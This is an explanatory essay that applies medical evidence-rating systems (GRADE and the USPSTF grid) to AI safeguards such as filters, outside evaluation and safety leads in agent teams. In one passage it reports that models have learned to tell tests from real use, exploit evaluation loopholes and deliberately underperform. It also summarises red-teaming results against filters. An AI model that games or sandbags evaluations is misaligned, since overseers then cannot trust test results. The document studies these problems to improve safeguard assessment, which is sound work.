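### A safety lead in a team of AI agents

Companies have begun giving work to teams of AI agents, which are language-model programs that can run code and message each other. A team can behave less safely than a single agent running on the same model. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why and tested several remedies, including making one agent responsible for safety.

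Each team had a manager and eight coders, all running on the same version of Claude, Anthropic's model. In one task, the team wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500 and missing a case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

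Treating *n* of the 100 test patients costs an average of 500 + 35*n* dollars, so the budget covers 14 patients. Since 28 had sepsis, any team that stayed within the budget had to miss at least half of the cases.

In the other task, the team wrote a program to recommend 50 of 90 news articles, half of which were misinformation. Most of the popular articles were misinformation, so a list with less misinformation got fewer views.

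The researchers randomly assigned how each team was organised and ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. In teams with a safety lead, the manager made one coder responsible for the whole program's safety and let it change anyone's code. The table shows how many percentage points this added to the safety score, compared with the same team without a lead. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation.

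| Claude model | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | −0.6 | −5.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +15.9 | −0.2 |
| Opus 4.6 | +37.6 | +7.0 |
| Opus 4.7 | +23.1 | +7.0 |
| Mythos Preview | +78.9 | +4.9 |
| All runs together | +26.4 | +1.5 (not statistically significant) |

**Starting level: high**, because of the random assignment.

**Risk of bias** doesn't change the rating, because the researchers scored each program on patients or articles that the agents hadn't seen, which leaves little room for judgment. The rating excludes a third task, writing consulting proposals, which is weaker evidence because another AI model graded the proposals and 124 of 150 runs dropped out of one comparison group.

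Publication bias does not change the certainty rating. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and its fellowship programme supported the research. But they published a disappointing result for the safety lead on the news task and reported that Anthropic's most capable model in the study had the largest safety gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task.

The evidence drops one level for **inconsistency** because only part of the variation has an explanation. On the sepsis task, teams running on Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 were already almost as safe as single agents, so a lead had little room to improve them. That doesn't explain the news task, where the teams scored 12 to 17 points below single agents on four of the five models and the lead recovered little of the difference.

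**Imprecision** does not change the rating further. The pooled estimate for the sepsis task is statistically significant, but repeated runs of one model are more like repeated measurements of one patient than like a group of patients. If each model counts as a single patient, the average gain is 31 points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to 68, which includes no effect. But the interval is wide because the models differ so much, and the step for inconsistency already accounts for that.

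**Indirectness lowers the certainty by one level.** The patients were synthetic, the models came from one company, and the researchers chose tasks in which safety conflicted with another goal. Still, a missed sepsis case in a simulation is a fairly close stand-in for the real harm, much as bone density is a closer stand-in for fractures than calcium level is.

The evidence earns a low certainty rating, so we can say only that naming a safety lead "may" reduce harm from what teams of agents build. The claim that a lead helps on the sepsis task earns a moderate rating because it doesn't lose a level for indirectness.

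Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification, which the manager drew up and shared with every coder, worked more reliably. It added 31.8 points on the sepsis task and 8.5 on the news task, and all five models improved on both. Reviewers might not rate this combination down for inconsistency, in which case it would reach moderate certainty.

### The four ratings side by side

| Safeguard | Outcome that matters | Starting level | Steps | Certainty | Certainty of a narrower claim |
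|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Attacks carried out with a model's help | High | Publication bias −1, indirectness −2 | Very low | Filters block most known attack prompts: moderate |
| Outside evaluation | Harm after release | Very low | None | Very low | Outside testers find weaknesses in safeguarded systems: moderate |
| Incident reporting | Similar incidents happening again | No outcome data | None | Very low by default | None |
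| Safety lead in an agent team | Harm from what the team builds | High | Inconsistency −1, indirectness −1 | Low | A lead helps on the sepsis task: moderate |

The evidence for a safety lead would earn a higher certainty grade than the evidence for filters, because researchers measured something closer to the harm in question. This is so even though filters have had thousands of hours of testing and probably matter more for preventing a catastrophe. A company that spent its budget in order of certainty would make the mistake of appointing safety leads for its agents before filtering requests about weapons.

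GRADE's lowest category is also too broad here. Filters and incident reporting both fall under "very low", although filters have strong experimental evidence on a surrogate outcome and incident reporting has no outcome data. Ratings of the narrower claims distinguish the safeguards better, but readers need to know which claim each rating is about.

### Why AI safeguards are harder to rate than medicines

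Attackers learn to get around safeguards. Blood clots don't adapt to blood thinners in this way, although bacteria and viruses do evolve, as the omicron variants showed. When Cunningham and colleagues had people attack the earlier type of filter again, testers found four attacks that got answers to every target question with half the detail an unprotected model gives. They needed 27 hours on average. The first prototype had been much stricter, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it shows that a record of zero successful attacks guarantees little.

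The newer type of filter did better, as testers found only one such attack against it, after 100 hours. They found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries against the new type and 13 in 695,000 against the old one, so the new type had less than half as many per query. But if each weakness is an independent event, the rate ratio of 0.47 has a 95% interval from about 0.11 to 2.1, so the new type could be worse. The interval is wide because precision depends on the number of weaknesses found rather than the number of queries, and testers found only 15.

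New models can turn existing studies into indirect evidence within months, whereas a ten-year-old drug trial usually still applies because human bodies have hardly changed. If Srinivasan and colleagues had tested only Opus 4.1, they would have concluded that a safety lead makes no difference on the sepsis task. On Mythos Preview, the same safeguard added 79 points.

The worst outcomes are rare or have never happened, so researchers can't count them. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% a year without a safeguard and 0.5% with it (the numbers are invented). The usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting the difference gives the number of years needed in each group:

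7.85 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) / (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 4,700.

Testing the safeguard would require observing the world for about 4,700 years with it and another 4,700 without it. Because there is only one world to observe, researchers can't enlarge the sample the way drug researchers can recruit more patients when an outcome is rare.

That leaves surrogate outcomes, which can be only weakly linked to real harm. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, even though their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable models.

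The link between knowledge and laboratory skill is another example. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate on biology questions and computer tasks as novices with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, where novices who used the models more were no more successful at one of the main tasks than those who used them less. Both studies measured how much models add to people's abilities, and neither measured how much a safeguard reduces that gain. But researchers could use the same design to compare filtered and unfiltered models on a harmless stand-in task, and reviewers might then rate the evidence on filters down by one level for indirectness instead of two.

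Models may also recognise when they are being tested. According to Bengio and colleagues, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, and some have deliberately underperformed in experiments. Doctors can blind patients to their treatment, and a tumour behaves the same way in a trial as outside one. To blind a model, an evaluator has to build a test that a very capable model can't tell from ordinary work. This problem affects outside evaluation most, because a model that behaves well only during testing would pass.

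Finally, developers run many of the tests on their own products and control what outsiders can check. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their filters to keep the system secure, which is sensible but prevents other researchers from repeating the work exactly. Drug companies also pay for trials of their own products, but a regulator may hold the full set of results, which is how researchers discovered the missing antidepressant trials. Bengio and colleagues report that AI developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards.

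### Why AI safeguards can be easier to test

Experiments on AI systems are often cheap and quick. Srinivasan and colleagues analysed 1,054 runs of the sepsis task and 1,079 of the news task without recruiting patients or waiting years for them to fall ill. They have released their code, so another team can repeat the experiment when a new model comes out. A medical panel that suspects its evidence is out of date may have to wait years for another trial, but an AI panel could make a rating expire with each major model release and ask for the tests to be repeated.

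Researchers can also start every run with an identical copy of the model and give each copy the same task, changing only the safeguard. In a drug trial, one group can end up slightly older or sicker by chance, even with random assignment. Using identical copies avoids such differences between groups. The remaining variation comes mostly from randomness in how the model responds, and more runs will average it out.

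A thousand more runs of the same five Claude models would narrow the interval for those five, but wouldn't show whether the result applies to other models, including those from other companies. Researchers would need to test more models to find that out, and Srinivasan and colleagues name this as the natural next step.

Agents leave written records of their work, which makes it easier to find out why a safeguard helps. Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and note whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases and tried to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 76% of the safety lead's benefit on the sepsis task. Teams without a lead often failed because each coder stuck to its own part and none checked the whole program. The researchers assigned the lead but not the behaviours, so this part of the study is observational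 and its rating would start at low.

Similar experiments could improve the evidence on outside evaluation. A developer could plant known flaws in copies of a model, randomly assign some copies to outside evaluators and the rest to its own staff, and count how many flaws each group finds. This would supply the comparison group that the UK institute's record lacks and take weeks rather than years.

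## From evidence to a strong recommendation or a letter grade

A recommendation depends on more than the certainty of the evidence. Even if reviewers are highly certain that a drug prevents strokes, a patient may refuse it because of its side effects or price. GRADE panels weigh such considerations before making a strong or conditional recommendation, which they publish next to the certainty rating. The USPSTF combines the certainty of the evidence and the size of the benefit in one letter grade.

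### What a GRADE panel weighs

GRADE panels fill in a form called an Evidence to Decision framework. The version for advising a whole health system has 12 questions. The panel judges whether the problem is serious enough to be a priority. It estimates the size of the benefits and harms, rates the certainty of the evidence, considers how much the people affected value each outcome, and decides whether the benefits outweigh the harms. Three more questions cover how much the measure costs, how good the evidence on costs is, and whether the benefit justifies the expense. The rest are about equity (whether the measure would widen or narrow gaps in health between groups), acceptability to the people involved, and feasibility.

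*GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) frameworks* (Alonso-Coello, Oxman and colleagues, 2016) applies the questions to whether people with an irregular heartbeat who take warfarin should switch to dabigatran, a newer blood thinner. In a trial that followed patients for about two years, dabigatran led to 11 fewer strokes and similar clots per 1,000 patients (6 to 15 fewer), but 4 more heart attacks (0 to 9 more). Patients who switch can stop the frequent blood tests that warfarin requires. Patients in the trial knew whether they were taking warfarin, which lowered the certainty of the evidence on strokes, deaths and bleeding from high to moderate.

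Cost counted against switching from warfarin to dabigatran, which would add €30 million a year for 66,000 patients. If the trial's results applied to all of them, dabigatran would prevent about 730 strokes in two years. That is a little over €80,000 per stroke prevented, before subtracting the savings on stroke treatment. The panel also thought dabigatran might help people who can't easily get to a clinic for blood tests, although it had no direct evidence of this.

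The panel conditionally recommended switching for patients whose warfarin treatment works poorly even though they take it as directed. It conditionally recommended against switching for patients who do well on warfarin, because switching might not reduce their strokes and warfarin is better value for them.

In GRADE, the lowest certainty rating among the critical outcomes sets the overall rating. Alonso-Coello and colleagues, who are among GRADE's developers, give the overall certainty as moderate, but their table lists heart attacks as a critical outcome with low certainty. The overall rating should therefore have been low.

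A panel advising individual patients might have reached a different answer from the same trial, because patients whose insurance covers dabigatran have little reason to care about the €30 million. *GRADE guidelines* (Andrews, Guyatt and colleagues, 2013) describes two panels that used one trial to compare aspirin with a more expensive drug, clopidogrel. The stroke panel recommended clopidogrel because it put a high value on a small reduction in strokes, while the panel on diseased arteries outside the heart and brain put a high value on avoiding a large expense and recommended aspirin. Andrews and colleagues consider both recommendations appropriate because each panel stated its values.

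A panel on AI safeguards would also have to state whose perspective it takes. A developer pays for a safeguard, but many of the people the safeguard protects are outsiders. A panel that counted only the developer's costs and benefits would recommend fewer safeguards than one that counted everyone's.

*Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) makes the form easier to use by separating primary from secondary considerations. The primary ones are the balance of benefits, harms and burdens; the certainty of the evidence; and patients' values. Cost, feasibility, acceptability and equity are secondary and matter most when a panel advises a whole population.

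### What "strong" and "conditional" mean

GRADE panels call a recommendation strong if they expect nearly everyone who understands the facts to follow it. For example, they strongly recommend folic acid before and during pregnancy because it prevents severe defects of the brain and spine, costs little and has no proven side effects.

Panels make a conditional recommendation when they believe that most informed people would follow it but a substantial number would not. For example, most women with early breast cancer would choose chemotherapy in addition to their main treatment, but some would decide that a small gain in survival isn't worth the suffering. GRADE also calls these recommendations "weak", a term some panels dislike because readers may confuse a weak recommendation with weak evidence or feel free to ignore it.

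Panels can recommend for or against a measure, either strongly or weakly. Andrews and colleagues explain what each strength means for the people who use the advice.

| Who uses it | Strong recommendation | Conditional recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Almost everyone would want the recommended choice | Most would want it, but many would not |
| Clinicians | Can spend less time on the decision and more on helping patients carry it out | Should help each patient reach a decision that fits their own values |
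| Policymakers | Can adopt it as policy in most situations | Need substantial debate with the people affected, and should expect practice to vary |

This is why only strong recommendations make good performance measures. Suppose that 70% of fully informed women would choose the chemotherapy (the figure is invented). If an insurer scored clinics by the share of women who receive it, a clinic that talked 95% of its patients into chemotherapy would score higher than one that explained the facts and respected patients' choices. The insurer could still score clinics on whether they informed patients properly. For strong recommendations, *UK clinical guideline for the prevention and treatment of osteoporosis* says that clinicians who depart from the advice should record why.

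The six companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire auditors, who could use the same distinction. An auditor could fairly mark a company down for lacking a strongly recommended safeguard. For a conditionally recommended one, the auditor could check only whether the company had considered it and had a sensible reason for its choice.

A strong recommendation isn't necessarily a high priority. Andrews and colleagues mention an English guideline that recommended a particular metal nail for one type of hip fracture. The recommendation had low priority because most surgeons already used the nail. When setting priorities, health officials also consider how common a problem is, how easily they can act on it, the total cost and the effect on inequality. So a company couldn't work out what to do first from a list of AI safeguards sorted by strength of recommendation.

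According to Guyatt, panels generally make strong recommendations only when the certainty of evidence is high or moderate, and conditional ones when it is low, except in some special circumstances.

### When the evidence is poor

Andrews and colleagues urge panels to recommend something even when certainty is low or the benefits and harms are closely balanced. Clinicians have to decide anyway, and they rarely have time to study the evidence as thoroughly as a panel does.

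A panel on drug-resistant tuberculosis did this for a new drug, bedaquiline. *GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) frameworks* (Alonso-Coello, Schünemann and colleagues, 2016) presents an adapted version of the case. The drug cleared the bacteria from more patients, but deaths were more common among those who took it, and the panel had very low confidence in the estimates. Its members couldn't agree on whether the benefits outweighed the harms, so they voted. Ten thought that they did, four thought the opposite and two abstained. The panel conditionally recommended the drug for patients with few other options, for at most six months, and planned to revise the recommendation as new data came in.

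A panel can also recommend a measure only for use in research. Andrews and colleagues think this is appropriate when there is too little evidence to support general use and more studies could greatly reduce the uncertainty at a reasonable cost. This keeps an untested measure from spreading too early. Doctors once gave pregnant women the drug diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriage, and some of the children later developed cancers or were infertile. Buying equipment too early also ties up money that could do more good elsewhere. Targeted unlearning is an AI safeguard that might suit a research-only recommendation, since attackers may be able to reverse it.

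### The USPSTF grid

The USPSTF judges the net benefit of a preventive service, meaning its benefit minus its harm when ordinary primary care practices offer it. It defines certainty as the likelihood that this judgment is correct.

Few large trials follow people from a screening test to their eventual health, so the Task Force often has to assemble a chain of evidence. For a cancer test, the links might be that the test finds tumours, early treatment shrinks them and patients with smaller tumours live longer. Under USPSTF's *Procedure Manual Section 6. Methods for Arriving at a Recommendation*, members rate the evidence as convincing, adequate or inadequate, and a clear gap in the chain means low certainty overall.

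If certainty is moderate or high, they then rate the net benefit as substantial, moderate, small, or zero/negative. They have no numerical cut-offs for these categories. Like GRADE reviewers, they care more about absolute than relative reductions in risk.

The USPSTF then reads the letter off a grid.

| Certainty of net benefit | Substantial | Moderate | Small | Zero or negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
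| High | A | B | C | D |
| Moderate | B | B | C | D |
| Low | I | I | I | I |

Each letter comes with a suggestion for clinicians:

- **A and B:** offer or provide the service.
- **C:** offer it to selected patients, depending on their circumstances and preferences.
- **D:** discourage its use.
- **I:** if you offer the service, make sure that patients understand the uncertainty.

B covers three cells. A service can get a B because its net benefit is certainly moderate, probably substantial, or probably moderate. A researcher would want to know which, because if the net benefit is probably substantial, better studies could raise the grade to an A. If it is certainly moderate, more studies are unlikely to change the grade, and the service itself would have to improve. The USPSTF explains its reasoning in the full statement, but someone who sees only the letter can't tell whether the evidence,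 the size of the benefit, or both kept the service from getting an A.

The Task Force blurred part of this distinction on purpose. Until 2007 it "strongly" recommended services with an A and merely recommended those with a B. Barton, Miller and colleagues explain in *How to read the new recommendation statement* (2007) that the Task Force dropped the word "strongly" because it cared more about clinicians offering both kinds of service than about showing them how the two differed. Treating A and B alike makes sense for a busy doctor, and US insurance coverage rules do the same, but it is less helpful for someone choosing what to fund or study.

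One service can receive different grades for different groups. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States Preventive Services Task Force*, screening for bowel cancer is graded B for people aged 45 to 49, A for those aged 50 to 75 and C for older people. A framework for AI could grade output screening separately for hosted models and for models with downloadable weights.

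### How the meaning of C changed

USPSTF's *Grade Definitions* reports three major revisions of the C grade since 1998. The underlying finding stayed the same, that benefits and harms are close and the net benefit is small, but the Task Force changed the advice it attached to this finding.

In the 1998 version, the Task Force made no recommendation for or against providing the service routinely, because it considered the balance too close to justify general advice. In 2007, it began recommending "against routinely" providing the service. Barton and colleagues call this perhaps the most important change in tone of that year's revision. The Task Force had evidence of a small net benefit but judged it too small to justify giving the service to everyone.

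USPSTF's *What the Grades Mean and Suggestions for Practice* still had the 2007 wording for a C grade in May 2008. The Task Force later replaced it with a softer, temporary text, under which clinicians "may provide" the service to selected patients, and marked that text as undergoing revision. Since July 2012, C has meant that the Task Force recommends "selectively" offering the service. The USPSTF now emphasises that the right choice depends heavily on a patient's values and usually requires a conversation with a clinician.

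The advice attached to a small net benefit went from neutral to negative to mildly positive, and these changes required no new studies. Someone comparing a C from 2005 with one from 2010 might think the evidence had got worse. The Task Force lists a change in a grade's definition as one reason a service's grade may change. Anyone who designs letter grades for AI safeguards should expect to revise the definitions too, and should print the date and definition next to each letter.

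### What an I statement means

The USPSTF gives a service an I when the evidence is "insufficient to assess the balance of benefits and harms." Studies may be missing, poor or contradictory. Since 2007, the Task Force has called the I a statement rather than a recommendation, because it advises neither for nor against the service.

An I is therefore very different from a D. The Task Force gives a D only when it has at least moderate certainty that the service has no net benefit or does more harm than good. An I leaves open every possibility, including a large benefit.

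A service can also get an I even after a good deal of research. When the Task Force reviewed screening for cognitive impairment, it found adequate evidence that some treatments improved some measures. But it found little evidence that the improvements were large enough to matter to patients, and no good data on how screening affected patients' and families' decisions. It concluded that the evidence of benefit was inadequate.

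Clinicians have told the Task Force that they find the lack of guidance frustrating. The Task Force has acknowledged that clinicians still have to advise patients, and it supplements I statements with information to help them.

### One AI safeguard in both systems

Suppose companies can rent a sealed-off computing environment for each of their AI agents, so that an agent can't reach customer records it doesn't need. The numbers here are invented. In randomised trials, serious leaks of customer data fall from 100 to 40 a year per 1,000 companies. Certainty is moderate, because all the trials used models from one developer. The only harm is that the agents work slightly more slowly. The rent is $60,000 a year per company.

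On the USPSTF grid, moderate certainty of a substantial net benefit earns a B. The rent doesn't affect the grade, because the Task Force doesn't consider financial costs when it weighs benefits and harms, although it may report them as background. Every company would therefore get the same advice to use the safeguard.

A GRADE panel advising a government would consider the rent, which comes to $60 million a year for 1,000 companies. The safeguard would prevent 60 leaks a year, at $1 million per leak. A bank could easily afford the rent, but a company with five employees might have to cut a job to pay for it, and might prevent more leaks by spending the money on something else. The panel would probably recommend the safeguard conditionally. Like the dabigatran panel, it could also give each group separate advice, perhaps a strong recommendation for banks and a conditional recommendation against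 the safeguard for very small firms.

The two systems can still agree. If leaks were so damaging that almost any company or government would pay $1 million to prevent one, the GRADE panel could make a strong recommendation. It could also make one if its mandate excluded cost, since the GRADE Working Group allows panels to differ on whether they consider resource use. In either case, readers would see "strong recommendation, moderate certainty" instead of a B.

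The USPSTF may count time and effort as a harm if a service takes much more of them than other services do. Suppose companies got the same protection by having employees approve each request for customer records, at $60,000 a year in wages. Oddly, the USPSTF could now count the cost, because it takes the form of working hours rather than a bill. But the grade would still be a B if the extra work reduced the net benefit from substantial to moderate, and would become a C only if the net benefit fell to small.

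The systems can also differ in the other direction. The crude screen for a fixed list of pathogen names has a small but well-established effect, which would make it a C on the grid. If it is almost free and rarely blocks a harmless answer, nearly every developer would want it, so a GRADE panel could recommend it strongly. GRADE's strong category can include both trivial and life-saving measures if hardly anyone would refuse them.

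For AI safeguards, GRADE and the USPSTF differ most when certainty is low. Their certainty levels don't match exactly, but filters, outside evaluation, incident reporting and safety leads all have low or very low certainty and would probably get an I under the USPSTF system. For filters, for example, the evidence doesn't link blocked prompts to prevented attacks. A GRADE panel could conditionally recommend some or all of these safeguards, and could treat a cheap one differently from an expensive one.

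### Choosing between the designs

Clinicians can read a letter quickly and know what to do. The grid also limits how much a panel can overstate weak evidence, since the panel can't give a B when certainty is low, however much it favors the practice. But if a framework for AI adopted the grid today, most of the safeguards its users hoped to choose between might get an I. Users would learn where research is missing but very little about what to do in the meantime.

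GRADE gives readers some advice in nearly every case and shows certainty and strength separately. But a recommendation can be "conditional" for several reasons. The breast cancer recommendation is conditional because women's values differ, the dabigatran one largely because of cost, and the bedaquiline one because nobody could be sure that the drug did more good than harm. The certainty rating helps identify the bedaquiline case, but readers have to look up the panel's reasons to tell the other two apart. An AI company needs those reasons because it may be able to afford an expensive safeguard but can't do much about missing evidence.

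GRADE panels can also publish their disagreements, as the tuberculosis panel did with its vote. The USPSTF needs two-thirds of its current members to approve a grade. It publishes no minority reports and doesn't record the vote count in its minutes, so readers can't tell a B grade that barely passed from a unanimous one.

An Italian panel on anaesthesia for chest surgery chose the USPSTF's system over GRADE because GRADE's detail takes so much work. *Recommendations from the Italian intersociety consensus on Perioperative Anesthesia Care* describes GRADE as taking too much time and money to be feasible in every field where a panel needs many recommendations and has little evidence. AI safety is such a field. A panel that answered all 12 questions for each of the 831 safeguards on the MIT team's list would have to make 9,972 judgments.

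Alonso-Coello and colleagues reply that the judgments are complex whichever system a panel uses, and they let panels take shortcuts. For example, a panel considering transplants of gut bacteria for a dangerous recurring infection didn't need to study the other questions in detail because the benefit was so large and the harms so small. Few AI safeguards have evidence that clear, so a panel reviewing them would save more time by merging duplicate entries and grading only the safeguards that companies are seriously considering.

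## Strong recommendations based on weak evidence

Most AI safeguards would probably get low or very low certainty ratings, and GRADE panels usually make only conditional recommendations on such evidence. But GRADE's developers allow exceptions. Andrews and colleagues describe five situations that may justify a strong recommendation based on low or very low certainty evidence (a "discordant recommendation").

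### The five situations

| Situation | Evidence | Strong recommendation | Medical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening condition | Low certainty that a treatment helps | For the treatment | Amphotericin for a severe fungal infection |
| Uncertain benefit, certain harm | Low certainty of benefit, high certainty of harm or great expense | Against the treatment | Head-to-toe scans to look for cancer |
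| Benefits seem equal, one option clearly safer or cheaper | Low certainty that benefits are equal, high certainty about the difference in harm or cost | For the safer or cheaper option | Antibiotics for an early stomach lymphoma |
| Benefits are equal, one option may be more harmful | High certainty that benefits are equal, low certainty about the extra harm | Against the option that may be more harmful | ACE inhibitors for high blood pressure in pregnancy |
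| Possible catastrophic harm | Low certainty that a treatment causes catastrophic harm | Against the treatment | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer |

In the fungal example, doctors can be highly certain that amphotericin is more toxic than the alternative, itraconazole, but only weak evidence suggests that it saves more lives. Andrews and colleagues reason that nearly every patient would accept the toxicity because the risk of death is so high. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for guideline writers that includes a table supplied by Guyatt, adds that the side effects must not be prohibitive and the extra cost must be small relative to the benefit.

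A World Health Organization (WHO) panel reasoned similarly about patients in hospital with avian flu. The evidence for the antiviral drug oseltamivir came from small case series, preclinical research and studies of seasonal flu, so the panel rated its certainty as very low. The panel still strongly recommended the drug, partly because the disease is so severe, and noted that treating occasional cases didn't cost much.

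The other examples don't depend on a patient being close to death. Nobody knows whether whole-body scans do any good, but they certainly produce false alarms, which cause anxiety and can lead to invasive tests. Antibiotics seem to work about as well against the stomach lymphoma as radiation or surgery, with clearly less harm, and doctors can still use those treatments if the antibiotics fail. A pregnant woman loses nothing by avoiding ACE inhibitors, because other drugs lower blood pressure equally well. Testosterone moderately improves bone density and muscle strength in men who lack it, but a panel of hormone specialists strongly recommended against it for men with prostate cancer because of weak evidence linking it to that cancer.

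According to Andrews and colleagues, a panel in any of these situations would feel little regret if later evidence proved it wrong. If the panel recommends amphotericin and it turns out to be no better than itraconazole, patients will have suffered extra side effects without benefit, but if the panel doesn't recommend it and it does save lives, patients will have died who could have been saved.

Panels recommended hormone replacement therapy without this safety margin. In the 1990s, observational studies suggested that it greatly reduced the risk of heart disease in women after menopause, and equally weak evidence suggested that it increased the risk of breast cancer. The panels' recommendations were strong, or doctors took them as strong, and many doctors urged their patients to use the therapy. Randomised trials later showed that it did not protect the heart, at least for women well past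 menopause, and that it did increase the risk of breast cancer. Most of these women were in no immediate danger, and a cautious woman who knew how weak the evidence was could sensibly have declined. Andrews and colleagues think the panels should have made a weak recommendation for the therapy, or perhaps even against it.

A panel can strongly recommend the more harmful or expensive option only in the life-threatening situation. In the others, it chooses the option that is, or seems likely to be, safer or cheaper.

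### Choosing between versions of an AI safeguard

Some choices between AI safeguards fit these situations easily. Cunningham and colleagues' newer filters use less computing power than the earlier type, and weak evidence suggests they are at least as hard to break. A company that already screens its model's outputs is therefore in much the same position as the lymphoma patient. A panel could strongly recommend the newer filters, and the company could switch back if they failed.

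A panel could also strongly recommend against using the first prototype of the earlier filters for ordinary customers. The prototype certainly refused too many harmless requests, and nobody knows whether it would prevent more attacks than the practical version that replaced it.

The reasoning in the blood pressure example also applies to an AI agent that does its job equally well with or without access to customer records. Even weak evidence that access leads to leaks would justify a strong recommendation against granting access, because the company gives up nothing by withholding it.

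### When a danger is life-threatening

It's harder to decide whether a company should use a costly safeguard at all. One example is output screening for a model that might help novices make a pathogen. The evidence suggests that screening prevents attacks, but with very low certainty. Using screening that proves useless would waste some computing power and inconvenience some biologists, whereas leaving out screening that would have stopped a pandemic could lead to enormous and permanent loss. On this reasoning, a panel could strongly recommend screening, as the WHO panel did with oseltamivir.

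Doctors know that a patient with a severe fungal infection is in danger and are unsure only about the drug's effect, but with AI the danger itself is often in doubt. For example, language models help novices answer biology questions, but it's much less clear that they help them work in a physical laboratory.

An outcome can't count as life-threatening just because it would be terrible if it happened. Otherwise, a panel could strongly recommend almost anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Oseltamivir makes sense for patients in hospital with avian flu, but the same evidence wouldn't justify giving it to a whole country every winter. Many AI safeguards are closer to treating the whole country, since they apply to millions of users, very few of whom are attackers.

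Small drawbacks therefore add up. The practical version of the earlier filters raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which means 380,000 extra refusals per 100 million requests. Most of these probably delay the user by a few minutes, so a panel could reasonably accept them in exchange for a chance of preventing a pandemic. A filter that refused 5% of requests, most of them harmless, would be harder to accept.

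A panel could avoid basing strong recommendations on imagined disasters by rating the danger separately from the remedy. For instance, it could strongly recommend screening only for models that tests have shown, with at least moderate certainty, to give novices substantial help with a dangerous task. Requiring this evidence might delay a safeguard, but a developer can run many capability tests in weeks, before release. If the panel can't wait that long, it should state that its recommendation rests on a judgment about urgency.

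Even in a life-threatening situation, a strong recommendation requires some evidence that the measure helps. Incident reporting for AI doesn't meet this requirement yet, because nobody has measured whether it prevents repeat incidents. Outside evaluation comes closer, since testers find weaknesses in models that already have safeguards. A panel could strongly recommend outside evaluation for a dangerous model if the developer also had to fix what the testers found.

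The same safeguard can qualify for a strong recommendation in one setting and not in another. Naming a safety lead takes little effort, so a panel might strongly recommend it for a team of agents building software to detect sepsis, where a missed case can kill. The panel should make the recommendation conditional for a team building a news recommender.

### When weak evidence points to catastrophe

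In GRADE, the possible catastrophe is a harm that the treatment might cause, so an AI panel first has to decide what counts as the treatment. If the panel asks whether a company should add a filter to its model, the filter is the treatment and a pandemic is something it might prevent. If the panel asks whether the company should release the model without a filter, the release is the treatment and a pandemic is its possible side effect. The release would then resemble testosterone, with well-established benefits and weak evidence of a terrible harm, and the panel could recommend strongly against it.

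The framing matters most for expensive safeguards, such as delaying a release by a year. If a panel views the delay as a treatment for a life-threatening danger, it might fail MAGICapp's condition that the extra cost be small relative to the benefit. If the panel views the release as a potentially catastrophic treatment, and the delay as a refusal to give it, the delay might pass. In medicine, the usual default is to give no treatment until somebody has shown that it works. People disagree about whether a new AI model should be released or held back by default, and a panel could settle much of that argument without noticing by how it words the question.

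GRADE's own descriptions differ on how large the benefit can be. Andrews and colleagues discuss treatments with "modest benefits", whereas the size of the benefit can vary in the table on MAGICapp. A developer who expects a model to speed up medical research could argue that its benefits are too large for the testosterone comparison, but would need evidence for that claim too.

Safeguards can also cause catastrophes. An AI system that helps run a power grid might have a switch that shuts it down whenever it behaves oddly. The switch may stop a dangerous malfunction, but a false alarm might cut power to hospitals. If the system rarely does anything dangerous, a panel could recommend strongly against the switch. If weak evidence suggests a catastrophe with or without the switch, the panel should make a conditional recommendation at most, because it could seriously regret either choice.

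### How often panels break the rule

In *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014), Alexander and colleagues reviewed the 116 guidelines that the WHO issued from 2007 to 2012. Forty-three of them used GRADE to rate both the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendations. These 43 guidelines contained 456 recommendations, of which 289 were strong. Of the strong recommendations, 33.0% were based on low certainty evidence and 22.5% on very low certainty evidence.

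Alexander, Brito and colleagues, in *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence* (2016), then had teams of reviewers classify these 160 discordant recommendations. Only 25 fitted one of the five situations. In 33 cases, the panel had underrated evidence that deserved moderate or high certainty. Another 29 were good practice statements, advice so well supported by indirect evidence that it doesn't need grading. The remaining 73 should have been conditional.

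Good practice statements may be common among AI safeguards too. Recording which version of a model is in use, for example, hardly needs a trial. A panel that graded such advice would rate the certainty of evidence as low and then have to explain its strong recommendation.

UpToDate, an online reference that doctors use to look up treatments, does better. In *UpToDate adherence to GRADE criteria for strong recommendations* (2017), Agoritsas and colleagues examined all 9,451 of its GRADE recommendations and had pairs of reviewers classify 349 strong ones based on weak evidence. The reviewers judged that only 60 of these, or 0.6% of all the recommendations, should have been weak.

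*Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* (Yao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) covers 12 guidelines from two American heart organisations and 69 from the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO). These organisations tell their panels to use an "evidence based" approach when there is enough evidence and to rely on expert consensus when there isn't. When the evidence was poor, the heart panels made 58% of their consensus recommendations strong, compared with 38% of their evidence-based ones. At ASCO, the figures were 32% and 27%. After Yao and colleagues accounted for differences between guidelines, the odds of a strong recommendation at ASCO were 2.9 times as high under consensus (95% interval 1.1 to 7.8).

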